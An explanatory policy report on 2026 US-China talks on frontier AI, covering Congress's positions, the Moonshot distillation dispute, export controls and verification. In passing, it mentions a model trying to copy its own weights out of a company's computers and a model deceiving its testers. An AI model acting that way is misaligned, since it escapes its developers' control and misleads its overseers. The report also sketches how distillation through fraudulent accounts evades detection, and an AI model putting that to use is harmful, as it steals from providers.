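The new arrangement depends heavily on Trump and Xi. In the November speech, Bessent said their relationship now defined relations between the two countries, and noted that the countries' leaders had never before met so often in a single year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Those meetings gave officials deadlines and a reason to reach agreements. They also tied the AI dialogue to trade relations, where the tariff truce is still unsettled, and the same officials will have to deal with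 both in Miami.

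## Do talks on frontier AI help Beijing?

Official talks have probably given Beijing little technology so far, because the two governments have mostly discussed incidents and how to report them. The charge that talks help China combines five claims: they leak technical knowledge, slow the leading country, lead to looser export controls, make China look responsible, and produce promises nobody can check. A treaty to pause AI development would raise all five concerns, while an emergency contact line would raise few.

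The charge drew the most attention in April 2026, five months before the New York talks, and its target was a senator rather than the administration.

### The Sanders panel

On April 29, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, hosted a public discussion at the Capitol on what he called the "existential threat" of AI. His panelists were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and two Chinese academics: Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan, who teaches at Tsinghua University. The Chinese academics took part online from China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), though Domino Theory reported that they were on stage with Sanders.

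Both Chinese guests have government ties. Xue chairs a national AI governance committee backed by China's science ministry, and Zeng has worked with him on it. The transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* shows them discussing regulation, child protection and general risks, not how to build models. Xue wanted "safe zones" where the two countries could develop safety standards together despite their rivalry. Zeng said nobody had a proven way to prevent a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at everything.

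The attacks began before the event, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and compared this to "channeling Hugo Chavez" for economic advice. He said the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

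Several Republicans in Congress also criticized Sanders. Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina wrote that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table", as Fox News (2026) reported. Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania told Fox that the panel was "crazy" given China's record of espionage and intellectual property theft. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security, according to Particle News. The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous "fantasy".

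Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). On May 11, days before Trump's visit to Beijing, he welcomed the news that the presidents would discuss AI (*Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). He wanted top scientists to "share technical information" and agree on red lines for dangerous AI behavior, and he wanted progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence. He cited Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's nuclear negotiations as a model.

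Three days later, Bessent told CNBC in Beijing that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state" bad actors. He had attacked Sanders's panel about two weeks earlier.

On July 21, Reuters reported that the administration planned formal AI talks with China in September. Webull's *Bernie Sanders Says Critics Were Wrong After Report Reveals US-China AI Talks* quotes Sanders's X post from that day. He wrote that critics had told him three months earlier that he was wrong to talk to American and Chinese scientists, and that the two governments were now doing "exactly what should have happened all along".

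### Did critics object to the talks or to Sanders?

Bessent objected mainly to who was talking and what they wanted. He was willing to discuss AI safety with Chinese officials himself, but wanted to do so from a position of strength and without limits on American companies. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and that Beijing was interested in guardrails because of that lead.

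Sanders had much larger goals. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) describes the idea of an AI race as the view of both parties, and Sanders opposed it. In March he had proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers, and many attacks on the panel treated it and the moratorium as one plan to slow the United States down. Sanders was right that the administration had come around to talking, but it had not adopted his reasons or goals.

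Other critics objected to the talks themselves. The columnist Jack Butler said the United States should not collaborate with China on AI, in a Wall Street Journal piece that Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026) reproduces. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, criticized the administration's plan for a dialogue after the May summit, telling Semafor, "I'm not sure that China is a trustworthy partner."

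Harrigan, McCormick and Crawford are harder to classify, because they were commenting on a panel that a political opponent was hosting. If they objected to all contact with Chinese AI experts, Trump's summits gave them much more to criticize.

### Leaks of technical knowledge

Blumenthal also warned of "the likelihood" that a dialogue would involve intellectual property theft. His warning assumes that American participants know something useful that Chinese developers do not, that they would reveal it in a meeting, and that the Chinese side could use it to build better models. The first assumption is reasonable because American companies lead the field. The second depends on the agenda and on who attends. There appears to be no public evidence that anything of value has leaked from an official session.

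Chinese companies also have easier ways to learn from American models. One is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A company can do this by opening accounts with a rival's service and sending it millions of questions, without seeing the rival's code or meeting its engineers.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese labs had held 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. OpenAI and Google reported similar attacks. Trump and Xi did not agree to reopen AI talks until May.

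Beijing could also benefit from espionage. On the day of Sanders's panel, Republican senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies to ask how they detect state-backed programs and corporate infiltration, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026).

### The Moonshot allegation

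In the best-known accusation, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said on July 22 that the government had information that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its Kimi K3 model. He wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models "to avoid detection", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. The administration also accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips improperly and threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026).

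Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Anthropic had released Fable to the public on July 1 and Moonshot had launched K3 on July 15, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes AI experts who called the accusation "political" or "reckless". They said it lacked evidence and that distillation might not be intellectual property theft, because copyright does not cover a model's output.

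The short interval makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's public version. But it does not rule out distillation, because a developer can add another model's answers in the last stage of training. Moonshot could also have used older American models.

China's first official response came on July 27. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published in translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the accusations baseless and a "double standard". The ministry both denied the charge and defended the practice, citing the short interval between the two releases and saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

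On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency widened the accusation in a joint advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation. According to MeriTalk, they said Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and three other companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation was a neutral method that developers use worldwide. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times.

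The wider pattern is credible because three competing American companies reported it separately before the government did. The claim about Fable and K3 is harder to judge because the administration does not appear to have published its evidence.

Even if the whole allegation is true, it is weak evidence that talks leak technology. Moonshot would have obtained the material through customer accounts, while the two governments were holding no AI talks. Canceling the September meeting would not have closed those accounts. The case does show that Chinese developers badly want the capabilities of American models, so they would presumably also want any technical details Chinese officials brought home from talks.

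### Slowing the leader

A column in Townhall describes this fear as a choice between building fast enough to stay ahead and slowing down "while Beijing leans on the gas". In a May 13 letter published in his office's *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026), Senator Jim Banks argues more specifically that the United States must be first to build AI that does AI research better than people do. Such a system could help build a stronger successor, which could in turn build a stronger one, so a small lead might grow quickly.

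Talks would cause this harm only if they produced limits on development that held back American companies more than Chinese ones. A small American lead would make any delay more dangerous. The Commerce Department estimated in the spring that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, according to Axios. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) cites a Stanford study that put the performance gap at only 2.7 percent.

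If the eight-month estimate is right, an eight-month American pause would let China catch up, provided its companies kept their usual pace. But if Chinese developers depend heavily on distilling new American models, as the administration argues, a pause in American releases would slow them too.

Nothing the two governments have announced would slow anyone's AI development. Before the May summit, experts told MeriTalk that a framework for talks on AI safety would not necessarily reduce competition between them. The objection is stronger against Sanders's treaty, or against the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which proposes that the two governments explore limiting the speed of development. A mutual limit would at least apply to China as well.

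Sanders's data center moratorium, by contrast, would restrict only the United States and would need no talks. Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat, called it "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an edge. Critics who fear an American slowdown have a better case against the moratorium than against talks.

### Looser export controls

Few critics openly claim that Beijing will demand advanced chips in exchange for cooperating on safety. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, came close in May when, as Trump went to Beijing, he argued against giving China access to Nvidia's most advanced chips. The worry is that the administration might come to value the meetings enough to make concessions to keep them going.

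So far, the evidence suggests that the talks have not helped Beijing loosen chip controls. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that the controls were "notably absent" from the May summit, partly because Beijing felt less need for relief as its own industry advanced. The Americans kept the controls out of the New York talks, and the Commerce Department moved to tighten them days before the Shenzhen summit.

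The risk remains because of who is negotiating. Bessent handles tariffs and rare earths with the same Chinese officials, so he has more to trade than an AI specialist would. In July, China's commerce ministry linked sanctions to the AI talks when it asked Washington, in a single answer, to stop threatening sanctions on AI companies and to strengthen the AI dialogue. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the Treasury has "no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". It warns that finance ministries could end up negotiating formal frameworks and binding commitments.

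### Standing as a responsible power

Harrigan's complaint about a "seat at the table" and Townhall (2026)'s complaint about "platforming" an adversary's representatives are both partly about prestige. The underlying argument is that if the United States treats China as a partner in AI safety, China will gain influence over global rules and use it to favor its own companies and system of government.

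China does seem to value the recognition. Xue's institute, the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, publicized the Sanders panel in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) as a joint warning by leading scholars from both countries. But a White House summit gives Beijing far more standing than a video call with a senator, so anyone who attacked the panel on this ground has a stronger reason to attack Trump's talks.

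Refusing to talk could also help Beijing, which could then present itself as the only one of the two powers willing to discuss safety. China already promotes its ideas at the United Nations, where the United States has voted almost alone against a resolution on military AI. Bessent's fear that another country will set the global standard is therefore at least as good a reason to take part in talks as to stay away.

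### Promises that nobody can check

Banks wrote in his letter that calls for arms control agreements on AI ignore the Chinese Communist Party's "long history of deception". He added that adversaries had often violated nuclear agreements, and that AI agreements would be harder to monitor. Butler made a similar point against Sanders's Cold War analogy, arguing that the Soviets frequently flouted agreements and that only "credible American force" made them comply.

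The technical reason, according to R Street, is that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". Inspectors in the 1920s could measure a battleship, and later ones could count missiles. An AI model is a computer file that its owner can copy, hide or change, and training one looks much like other data center work from the outside.

The Moonshot case is weak evidence that China breaks promises, because Beijing does not appear to have promised to stop distillation. It is better evidence that promises about AI are hard to verify. Anthropic ran the service that Moonshot allegedly misused and could search its own records, yet the two governments still disagree about what happened. A promise about training inside Chinese data centers would be much harder to check, since no American company would have records of the training.

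This is a good objection to a pause or a treaty but a poor one to talks. Banks himself wrote that it was "wholly appropriate" for AI to be on the agenda in Beijing. Under the test he proposed, it is worth asking China to match any policy that America would be right to adopt for its own security even if China cheated.

Safety testing of new models before release would pass, because Americans benefit from it whatever China does. A rule requiring American companies to report serious incidents to their government would probably pass too. A pause would fail, because China would gain the lead if it cheated. R Street takes a compatible position in its subtitle, which advises Washington to talk but not sign anything.

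An incident alert is harder to judge. It could help the United States by preventing a misunderstanding, even if Beijing never sent alerts of its own, but it would also reveal an American failure to a rival.

### The case for talking

Former officials who defend the talks say they help the United States learn about a rival. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society event in July that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its failures. Without contact, she said, Americans would lose the ability to understand where China is vulnerable, "much less how to exploit it", according to Chow.

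Chu and Blumenthal are describing the same process. If American officials can learn from their Chinese counterparts, Chinese officials can learn from them too, and the country with the better models has more to lose. The United States may still gain more, because American companies publish a good deal and Chinese ones have become harder to reach. In July a delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the commission's first trip to China in seven years but failed to get meetings with some of the leading technology companies. The commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, called this "itself a data point", according to *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026).

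An official channel is worth more when there are fewer other contacts, but Beijing will also control what its officials disclose there. Asia Society warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and follow up on decisions, an agreement between leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". The insight Chu hopes for would depend on including people with technical knowledge in the talks.

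The other main defense of talks is that accidents and misuse cross borders. Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the administration's plan partly because both countries face threats from AI. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe traveling to China in the spring, as private researchers rather than government representatives, to bring up the risk of losing control of AI.

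On this view, talks can help both Beijing and the United States. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that gives hackers working attack code. If the company had tested for that ability and removed it, Americans would be safer and the company would also have a better product. Americans already use many Chinese models, which in July handled a record 58 percent of the text that US companies processed on one platform, according to figures on Webull.

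The shared-risk argument holds only if talks change what companies do, and there is little evidence of that. The two governments have announced a channel and further meetings, but no model is known to have changed as a result.

### Which topics carry the most risk?

How much a meeting could help Chinese developers depends on its subject. The ratings below are judgments about what a competent developer could do with the information.

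| Topic | What the other side could learn | Transfer risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contact points | Which office answers and how to reach it | Very low |
| Incident notices | That a failure occurred and what kind of system was involved | Low, if the notice omits the method of attack |
| Red lines for dangerous AI behavior | What worries the other government | Low |
| Evaluation methods | How to find dangerous abilities in a model | Low for published methods; high for unpublished tests and results |
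| Security practice | How companies protect model files and catch distillation | High in detail |
| Joint technical research | Ways to make models more reliable, and so more useful | Moderate to high |
| Access to models | What an unreleased model can do | Very high |

Evaluation methods are risky to share because they can also be used to train models. To find out whether a model can break into computers, testers build practice networks with hidden flaws and record which flaws the model exploits. A developer who obtained the networks could train a model on them to make it better at hacking. Sharing unpublished results would also show where American models are strong or weak.

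Sharing security practices has a similar problem. An American company might explain that it spots distillation by looking for many new accounts that ask similar questions. This would help a Chinese company protect its own models, but anyone copying American models would also learn to spread out their accounts and vary their questions.

Proposals for the talks vary widely in what the two countries would share. Brookings recommends keeping access to models out of the discussions, and Semafor notes that Anthropic refused to give Beijing access to Mythos. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, suggests starting with information about risks and how to assess them. The Center for American Progress wants the two countries to share AI research, and Sanders asked for scientists to exchange technical information. The objection that talks could leak information to Beijing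 applies much more to these last two proposals than to the alert channel.

The official agenda has begun to move toward the riskier topics, since Bessent now expects an exchange of testing practices as well as incident alerts. Exchanging testing practices could do more for safety than an alert, because it might prevent an incident. American officials could limit the risk by sharing methods that companies have already published and withholding test materials and results.

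### Would the same objections apply to a nuclear pledge?

Critics could make the same five claims about a promise with China to keep human control of nuclear launch, such as the one Biden and Xi made in Lima. Three of them would be weak:

- **Leaks.** A one-sentence promise reveals no technology. A detailed discussion of how software supports nuclear command and control would be extremely sensitive, but the governments can make the promise without it.
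- **Slowing the leader.** The United States already intends to keep people in charge of launch decisions, so it would not give up any capability it wants.
- **Export controls.** Beijing could ask for a concession in return, but it already supports human control on its own, which leaves Washington little reason to pay.

The claim about standing would apply fully to the pledge. China could use it to look responsible while expanding its nuclear arsenal, a buildup that American diplomats criticized at the UN in 2025.

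A rule requiring human control of nuclear weapons would be at least as hard to verify as an agreement on frontier AI. Banks is right that nuclear arms control can be easier to monitor, but that is because inspectors can count missiles and launchers. They cannot tell by looking at a missile whether a person or a program would decide to fire it, and a government could change the software after the inspectors left.

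Critics probably raise these objections less often against the nuclear pledge because the United States would lose little if China cheated. If China secretly automated its launch decisions, the danger would be serious, but the American promise would not have caused it. Most American officials would still want a person to make their own country's decision. The pledge therefore passes Banks's test easily. But if China broke an agreement to pause AI development, it could gain a lead that the United States might not be able to close.

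The nuclear rule also has political advantages. It threatens no company's products, and the Pentagon says it already follows the rule. At Sanders's panel, Zeng said there was "no reason" to give AI the decision over nuclear weapons. The published attacks on the event focused on his ties to Beijing and on the AI race, and did not address that remark.

A more demanding nuclear pledge would meet more resistance. If it required inspections, or an account of how each side uses AI in missile warning, both militaries would have to disclose secrets, and critics would have good reason to worry about leaks.

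## Where does Congress stand on frontier AI talks with China?

Congress has neither endorsed nor forbidden official talks with China on frontier AI. In September 2026, 29 House Democrats and 17 Senate Democrats sent the administration separate letters supporting talks. The senators also wanted a formal agreement. A few Republican senators have backed limited talks or praised Trump's contacts with Xi. The parties agree much more on restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and some of the Democrats who want talks also want tighter limits on chips.

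### What the two letters asked for

Representatives Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs led the House letter. Meeks is the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee. They sent it to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio on September 18, two days before Bessent met He Lifeng in New York. The signers had four goals, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026):

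- shared safety standards and red lines
- a permanent crisis channel, which either government could also use to report unusual events
- action to keep advanced AI capabilities from spreading to third parties
- contact between American and Chinese researchers on AI safety

They wrote that a dialogue should be "focused and practical", and their four goals do not include a pause or a treaty.

A week later the White House announced an incident channel, which partly met the second request. The letter probably had little influence on this, because officials had been discussing such a channel since the spring. Bessent and He also talked about keeping AI away from groups other than governments, which is close to the third goal. The two governments have not announced shared red lines or a program for researchers.

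Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and 16 colleagues wrote to Trump on September 23, the day before Xi's visit to the White House. They wrote "We support this dialogue" about his plan to discuss AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. But they wanted a formal agreement on how both countries develop, test and use frontier AI. It would cover testing standards, monitoring of models, human control of autonomous systems, and technical ways to check that each side complied.

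The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, according to *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS. Enikos' *Politico* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, describes the request as a mutual slowdown or even a temporary pause. Asking a president to consider a pause is weaker than endorsing one, so the request doesn't show that all 17 senators support stopping AI development.

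In their letter, the senators partly answered the objection that nobody could check an AI agreement. They compared the task to nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union, which produced verifiable agreements, and called for similar technical work on AI. They did not want American safeguards to wait for that work. They noted that US testing of models before release was voluntary, and they were unsure how consistently China applied its own rules.

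Trump did not take up the larger requests and said soon after the summit that he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

The House signers were about one in seven House Democrats, and the Senate signers were more than a third of the Democratic caucus. Members often leave letters unsigned for reasons unrelated to the subject, so these shares are a minimum for Democratic support. Other Democrats preferred a wider negotiation. *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (Gold, 2026) reported on a draft letter in which Yassamin Ansari of Arizona urged Trump to lead an effort to create a global framework. Ansari also signed the letter on China four days later.

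### Who supports both agendas?

Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, the Democrats who introduced the 2023 House bill on nuclear launch, signed the House letter. Encode credited Jacobs, who helped lead the letter, and other members with championing section 1638. Juan Ciscomani and Zach Nunn, the two Republican sponsors of the 2023 bill still in the House, did not sign it.

Senator Elizabeth Warren cosponsored the 2023 nuclear bill and signed Van Hollen's letter. Other Senate cosponsors may also have signed, because IANS names only five of the 17 signers: Van Hollen, Warren, Maria Cantwell, Ben Ray Luján and Tammy Duckworth. IANS describes all 17 as Democrats, and Van Hollen also called the group Senate Democrats in his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service.

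The lack of Republican names is weak evidence that Republicans oppose talks. Democratic committee leaders organized the House letter, and there is no sign that they asked Republicans to join. Members of a president's party can also raise such matters privately to avoid appearing to correct him in public.

### What Republicans have said

James Lankford of Oklahoma has gone furthest among the Republicans who have commented. In May he told Semafor that the two countries needed to discuss "parameters" for AI so that there would be "some kind of international agreement". He did not say what the agreement should contain, but he was asking for more than the administration, which has not sought an agreement of any kind.

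In his May letter, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana urged officials to pursue a "less ambitious, narrower range" of issues and rejected both a "grand bargain" and an AI version of arms control. According to his office, he also criticized people who want the government to leave AI alone and wrote that it was unresolved whether developers could keep powerful systems under control.

Banks also asked which incidents AI companies should have to report to the US government immediately. His examples included China stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a model trying to copy its own weights out of a company's computers. Banks framed the question as a matter of American security, but a reporting duty would also fill a gap in the incident channel.

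Senator Steve Daines of Montana praised the September summit for bringing stability and noted that Bessent and He had discussed AI directly, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026). He also warned that the United States had to keep its lead. His remarks support contact between the two governments, but he did not endorse any specific commitment on AI.

John Moolenaar of Michigan, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, is more doubtful about agreements with Beijing in general. In December 2024 he objected when the outgoing Biden administration renewed a science and technology agreement with China, although the new version excluded AI. As Trump's Beijing summit began in May 2026, he told NPR that Washington should first measure whether China had kept its earlier promises (TSPR, *A look at Trump's goals for his summit in China*, 2026).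 He did not address AI safety talks in that interview, and his standard would be hard to apply to them because the two governments have so far promised little more than to meet and share information.

Several other prominent Republicans do not appear to have taken a public position on the 2026 talks. They include Tom Cotton of Arkansas, who has focused on chips, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, who helped write a bipartisan Senate roadmap for AI policy in 2024. Discussing domestic rules in September, Majority Leader John Thune said Congress could put guardrails around "more consequential threats" without harming the country's ability to stay ahead (quoted in *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in*, 2026).

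| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Some official dialogue on AI risk | 29 House signers; 17 Senate signers; Andy Kim is open to it | Lankford; Banks, if narrow |
| A crisis or incident channel | 29 House signers | Nobody prominent has asked for one |
| A formal agreement with verification | 17 Senate signers | Lankford wants "some kind" of agreement; Banks rejects arms-control-style deals |
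| Considering a mutual pause | 17 Senate signers | No known supporter |
| Doubts about talks | Blumenthal | Harrigan, McCormick and Crawford attacked the Sanders panel |
| Tighter limits on chips for China | Schumer, Warren, Slotkin, Coons, Kim | Moolenaar, Cotton, Banks, Ricketts |

The table does not include members who have criticized Trump's China policy as a whole. In May, ten Democrats on the Foreign Relations Committee, including Van Hollen and Duckworth, said dialogue with China was "important to maintain" but that Trump had failed to advance any important objective in Beijing (*Senate Foreign Relations Democrats Statement on Trump-Xi Summit*, Senator Merkley's office). In September, Ron Wyden of Oregon accused Trump of "giving away the store" over farm purchases and rare earths. A Democrat could make either criticism and still want the AI talks to continue.

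### The separate dispute over chips

On the day Van Hollen sent his letter, Warren joined Schumer and Kim at a news conference to demand votes on export controls. Warren had just asked Trump to negotiate with Xi over AI safety, but she said Congress should set chip policy by law rather than leave it to talks between the administration and China. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) also quotes Schumer accusing Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls".

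The administration had loosened some controls so that Nvidia and its competitor AMD could sell certain chips in China. Nvidia received licenses in May to sell its older H200 chips there, but those sales made up less than 1 percent of its second-quarter data center revenue. A White House spokesperson replied to Schumer that Trump's export controls were the most rigorous in modern history and that Democrats had stood by while Biden let critical technology go abroad.

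Republicans support much of the legislation that Schumer wanted. Cotton's bill would require advanced chips to have location tracking, and exporters would have to tell the government if someone diverted or tampered with them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42 to 0 in March. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced another bill with Schumer, Kim and Republican Jim Risch. It would direct US officials to work with allied countries to keep chipmaking equipment from manufacturers in adversary nations. If an ally did not adopt matching controls, American rules would apply to its companies.

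Senate Republicans agreed to put both bills in a large package of amendments to the fiscal 2027 NDAA. The bills therefore depend on the same stalled defense bill as the ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, but they have much stronger opponents. Industry groups wrote to congressional leaders in September asking them to keep Cotton's bill out, and the Dutch government objected to Ricketts's bill on behalf of ASML, a major maker of chipmaking equipment.

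The bipartisan agreement on chips began before the 2026 talks. In October 2025, Schumer and 11 other Democrats, including Slotkin, Coons and Luján, urged Trump not to bargain with AI chips in trade negotiations, according to Senate Democrats. The next month, Coons introduced a resolution, cosponsored by Cotton, against letting China have the chips needed for frontier AI, according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025).

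In April 2026 Banks introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which is also about chip exports. His cosponsors were Warren, Cotton, Ricketts and the Democrats Catherine Cortez Masto and Jeanne Shaheen, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). A House bill of the same name would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips, much as it can with arms exports.

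Moolenaar would allow some sales to China. He told NPR that export controls should let China improve "incrementally but not exponentially", and proposed a limit that would rise as technology advances. In June he praised the administration for blocking sales to Chinese companies outside mainland China, and promoted his SCALE Act as a way to set a clear standard, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026). By November he said it was urgent for Congress to pass bipartisan export control legislation, as the committee reported in *ICYMI* (2026).

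A member can support both chip limits and talks without contradiction. The limits slow China's progress whether or not it cooperates, while talks may reduce dangers that neither country can handle alone. Duckworth, who signed Van Hollen's letter, had also cosponsored a May resolution calling for a tough line on China before the Beijing summit. Senator Coons's office (2026) lists seven Democrats and nine Republicans, including Slotkin, Young, Banks and the Armed Services chairman, Roger Wicker.

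The two policies could still conflict. China says bills like these would disrupt trade and the semiconductor supply chain, and it could refuse to discuss safety while Congress was passing them. So far it has kept meeting American officials despite the pending bills and the tighter rules the Commerce Department announced before the Shenzhen summit. Writing controls into law would also leave Bessent less to offer in a wider bargain. Members who fear he might trade chips for cooperation would see that as an advantage.

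### Would existing restrictions stop the talks?

The Wolf Amendment is the closest thing to a legal ban on cooperation with China. Congress passed it in 2011 and has renewed it each year in spending laws. It is best known for limiting NASA, but it also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, leads.

Neither agency may spend money to cooperate bilaterally with China or a Chinese-owned company unless Congress specifically authorizes it. An activity is exempt if the agency, after consulting the FBI, certifies in advance that the activity carries no risk of giving China information with security or economic implications, and that it will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations.

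The amendment does not cover the Treasury, State or Commerce departments, so it does not block talks led by Bessent. It would matter if the White House wanted Kratsios's staff to supply technical expertise. His staff could seek an exception, but it would be hard to certify that there was no risk if the meeting covered unpublished test results.

They could also argue that the restriction is unconstitutional. In 2011 Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, took part in official talks with China despite the new ban. Justice Department lawyers concluded that Congress could not stop his office from conducting diplomacy for the president. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that Holdren's office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. The episode suggests that a president would probably ignore a similar ban on AI talks, though Congress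 could make the meetings more awkward.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a much wider separation in January 2025. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban importing Chinese AI technology and exporting American AI technology to China. It would also bar Americans from investing in Chinese AI and from doing AI research in China or with a broad range of Chinese organizations. The bill has not become law.

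Hawley's bill could make the researcher contact in the House letter nearly impossible, though it would not directly forbid an official meeting, an alert or an exchange of published safety principles. If an American university and a Chinese one wanted to study how to detect a model that deceives its testers, their work would probably count as AI research even though its purpose was safety. The import ban might also make it harder for Americans outside government to download and test Chinese models.

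More concern about AI risk in Congress will not necessarily produce more support for talks with Beijing. Hawley takes the dangers of AI seriously, and later in 2025 he and Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to submit to a federal evaluation program. Yet Hawley wants to cut AI ties with China, and Blumenthal is wary of the talks.

The fiscal 2026 NDAA contains limits that are already law. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, describes three of them:

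- Section 1532 keeps the Defense Department from using AI models made by DeepSeek or by companies linked to its funder. It also tells the defense secretary to consider restricting AI from other companies in adversary nations.
- Section 6604 effectively bans DeepSeek's app from the intelligence community's national security systems.
- The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act sets rules to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, semiconductors and high-performance computing.

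None of these provisions appears to prevent diplomats from discussing incidents or testing. The first two concern the software agencies use and could complicate a plan for Pentagon or intelligence staff to test a DeepSeek model jointly with Chinese experts, but that would go far beyond the current dialogue. The Commerce Department can still assess Chinese models, as it did with DeepSeek's in the spring.

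The COINS Act could affect the talks indirectly. Bessent negotiates with Beijing about AI while his department, the Treasury, writes the act's detailed rules on which American investments in Chinese AI to restrict. Chinese negotiators could ask him to soften those rules in exchange for progress on safety. He would have some room to do so because the act lets the Treasury modify its existing regulations, but he could not repeal the law.

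### Congress has not paid for talks

No bill appears to require or fund frontier AI talks with China. The September letters were requests that the administration could legally ignore. By contrast, the COINS Act authorizes $150 million a year for two years to carry out the investment limits. According to Kraus, that is about nine times the annual sum the Treasury requested for its program in early 2024.

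Congress could support the talks without trying to dictate what a president says to Xi. It could pay for technical staff, require regular reports, or require American companies to disclose serious incidents. These measures would address practical weaknesses in the channel, and a reporting requirement fits the questions Banks raised. They would also let members check whether officials were disclosing too much.

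Congressional leaders of both parties appoint the members of the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the subject. The commission's leading recommendation in 2024 was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. The proposal was aimed at winning a race with China, although the United States could pursue it and still exchange warnings with China.

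The commission also sees value in contact with China. It sent a delegation to Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai in July 2026 to gather information for its annual report to Congress. The delegation met Chinese officials, think tank experts, diplomats and business representatives, but major technology companies refused to meet it. Analysts told Razdan that the refusals reflected Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy. The trip coincided with the American accusations against Moonshot, which may have made the companies more cautious.

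Either side in Congress could cite the refusals. Skeptics can argue that Beijing wants the prestige of official talks without letting Americans learn much, while supporters can argue that the loss of other contacts is a reason to keep the official ones. Either side could also ask that technical staff from the companies take part in the talks, or at least supply the information that officials exchange. The September letters did not emphasize this.

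### Positions after the midterm elections

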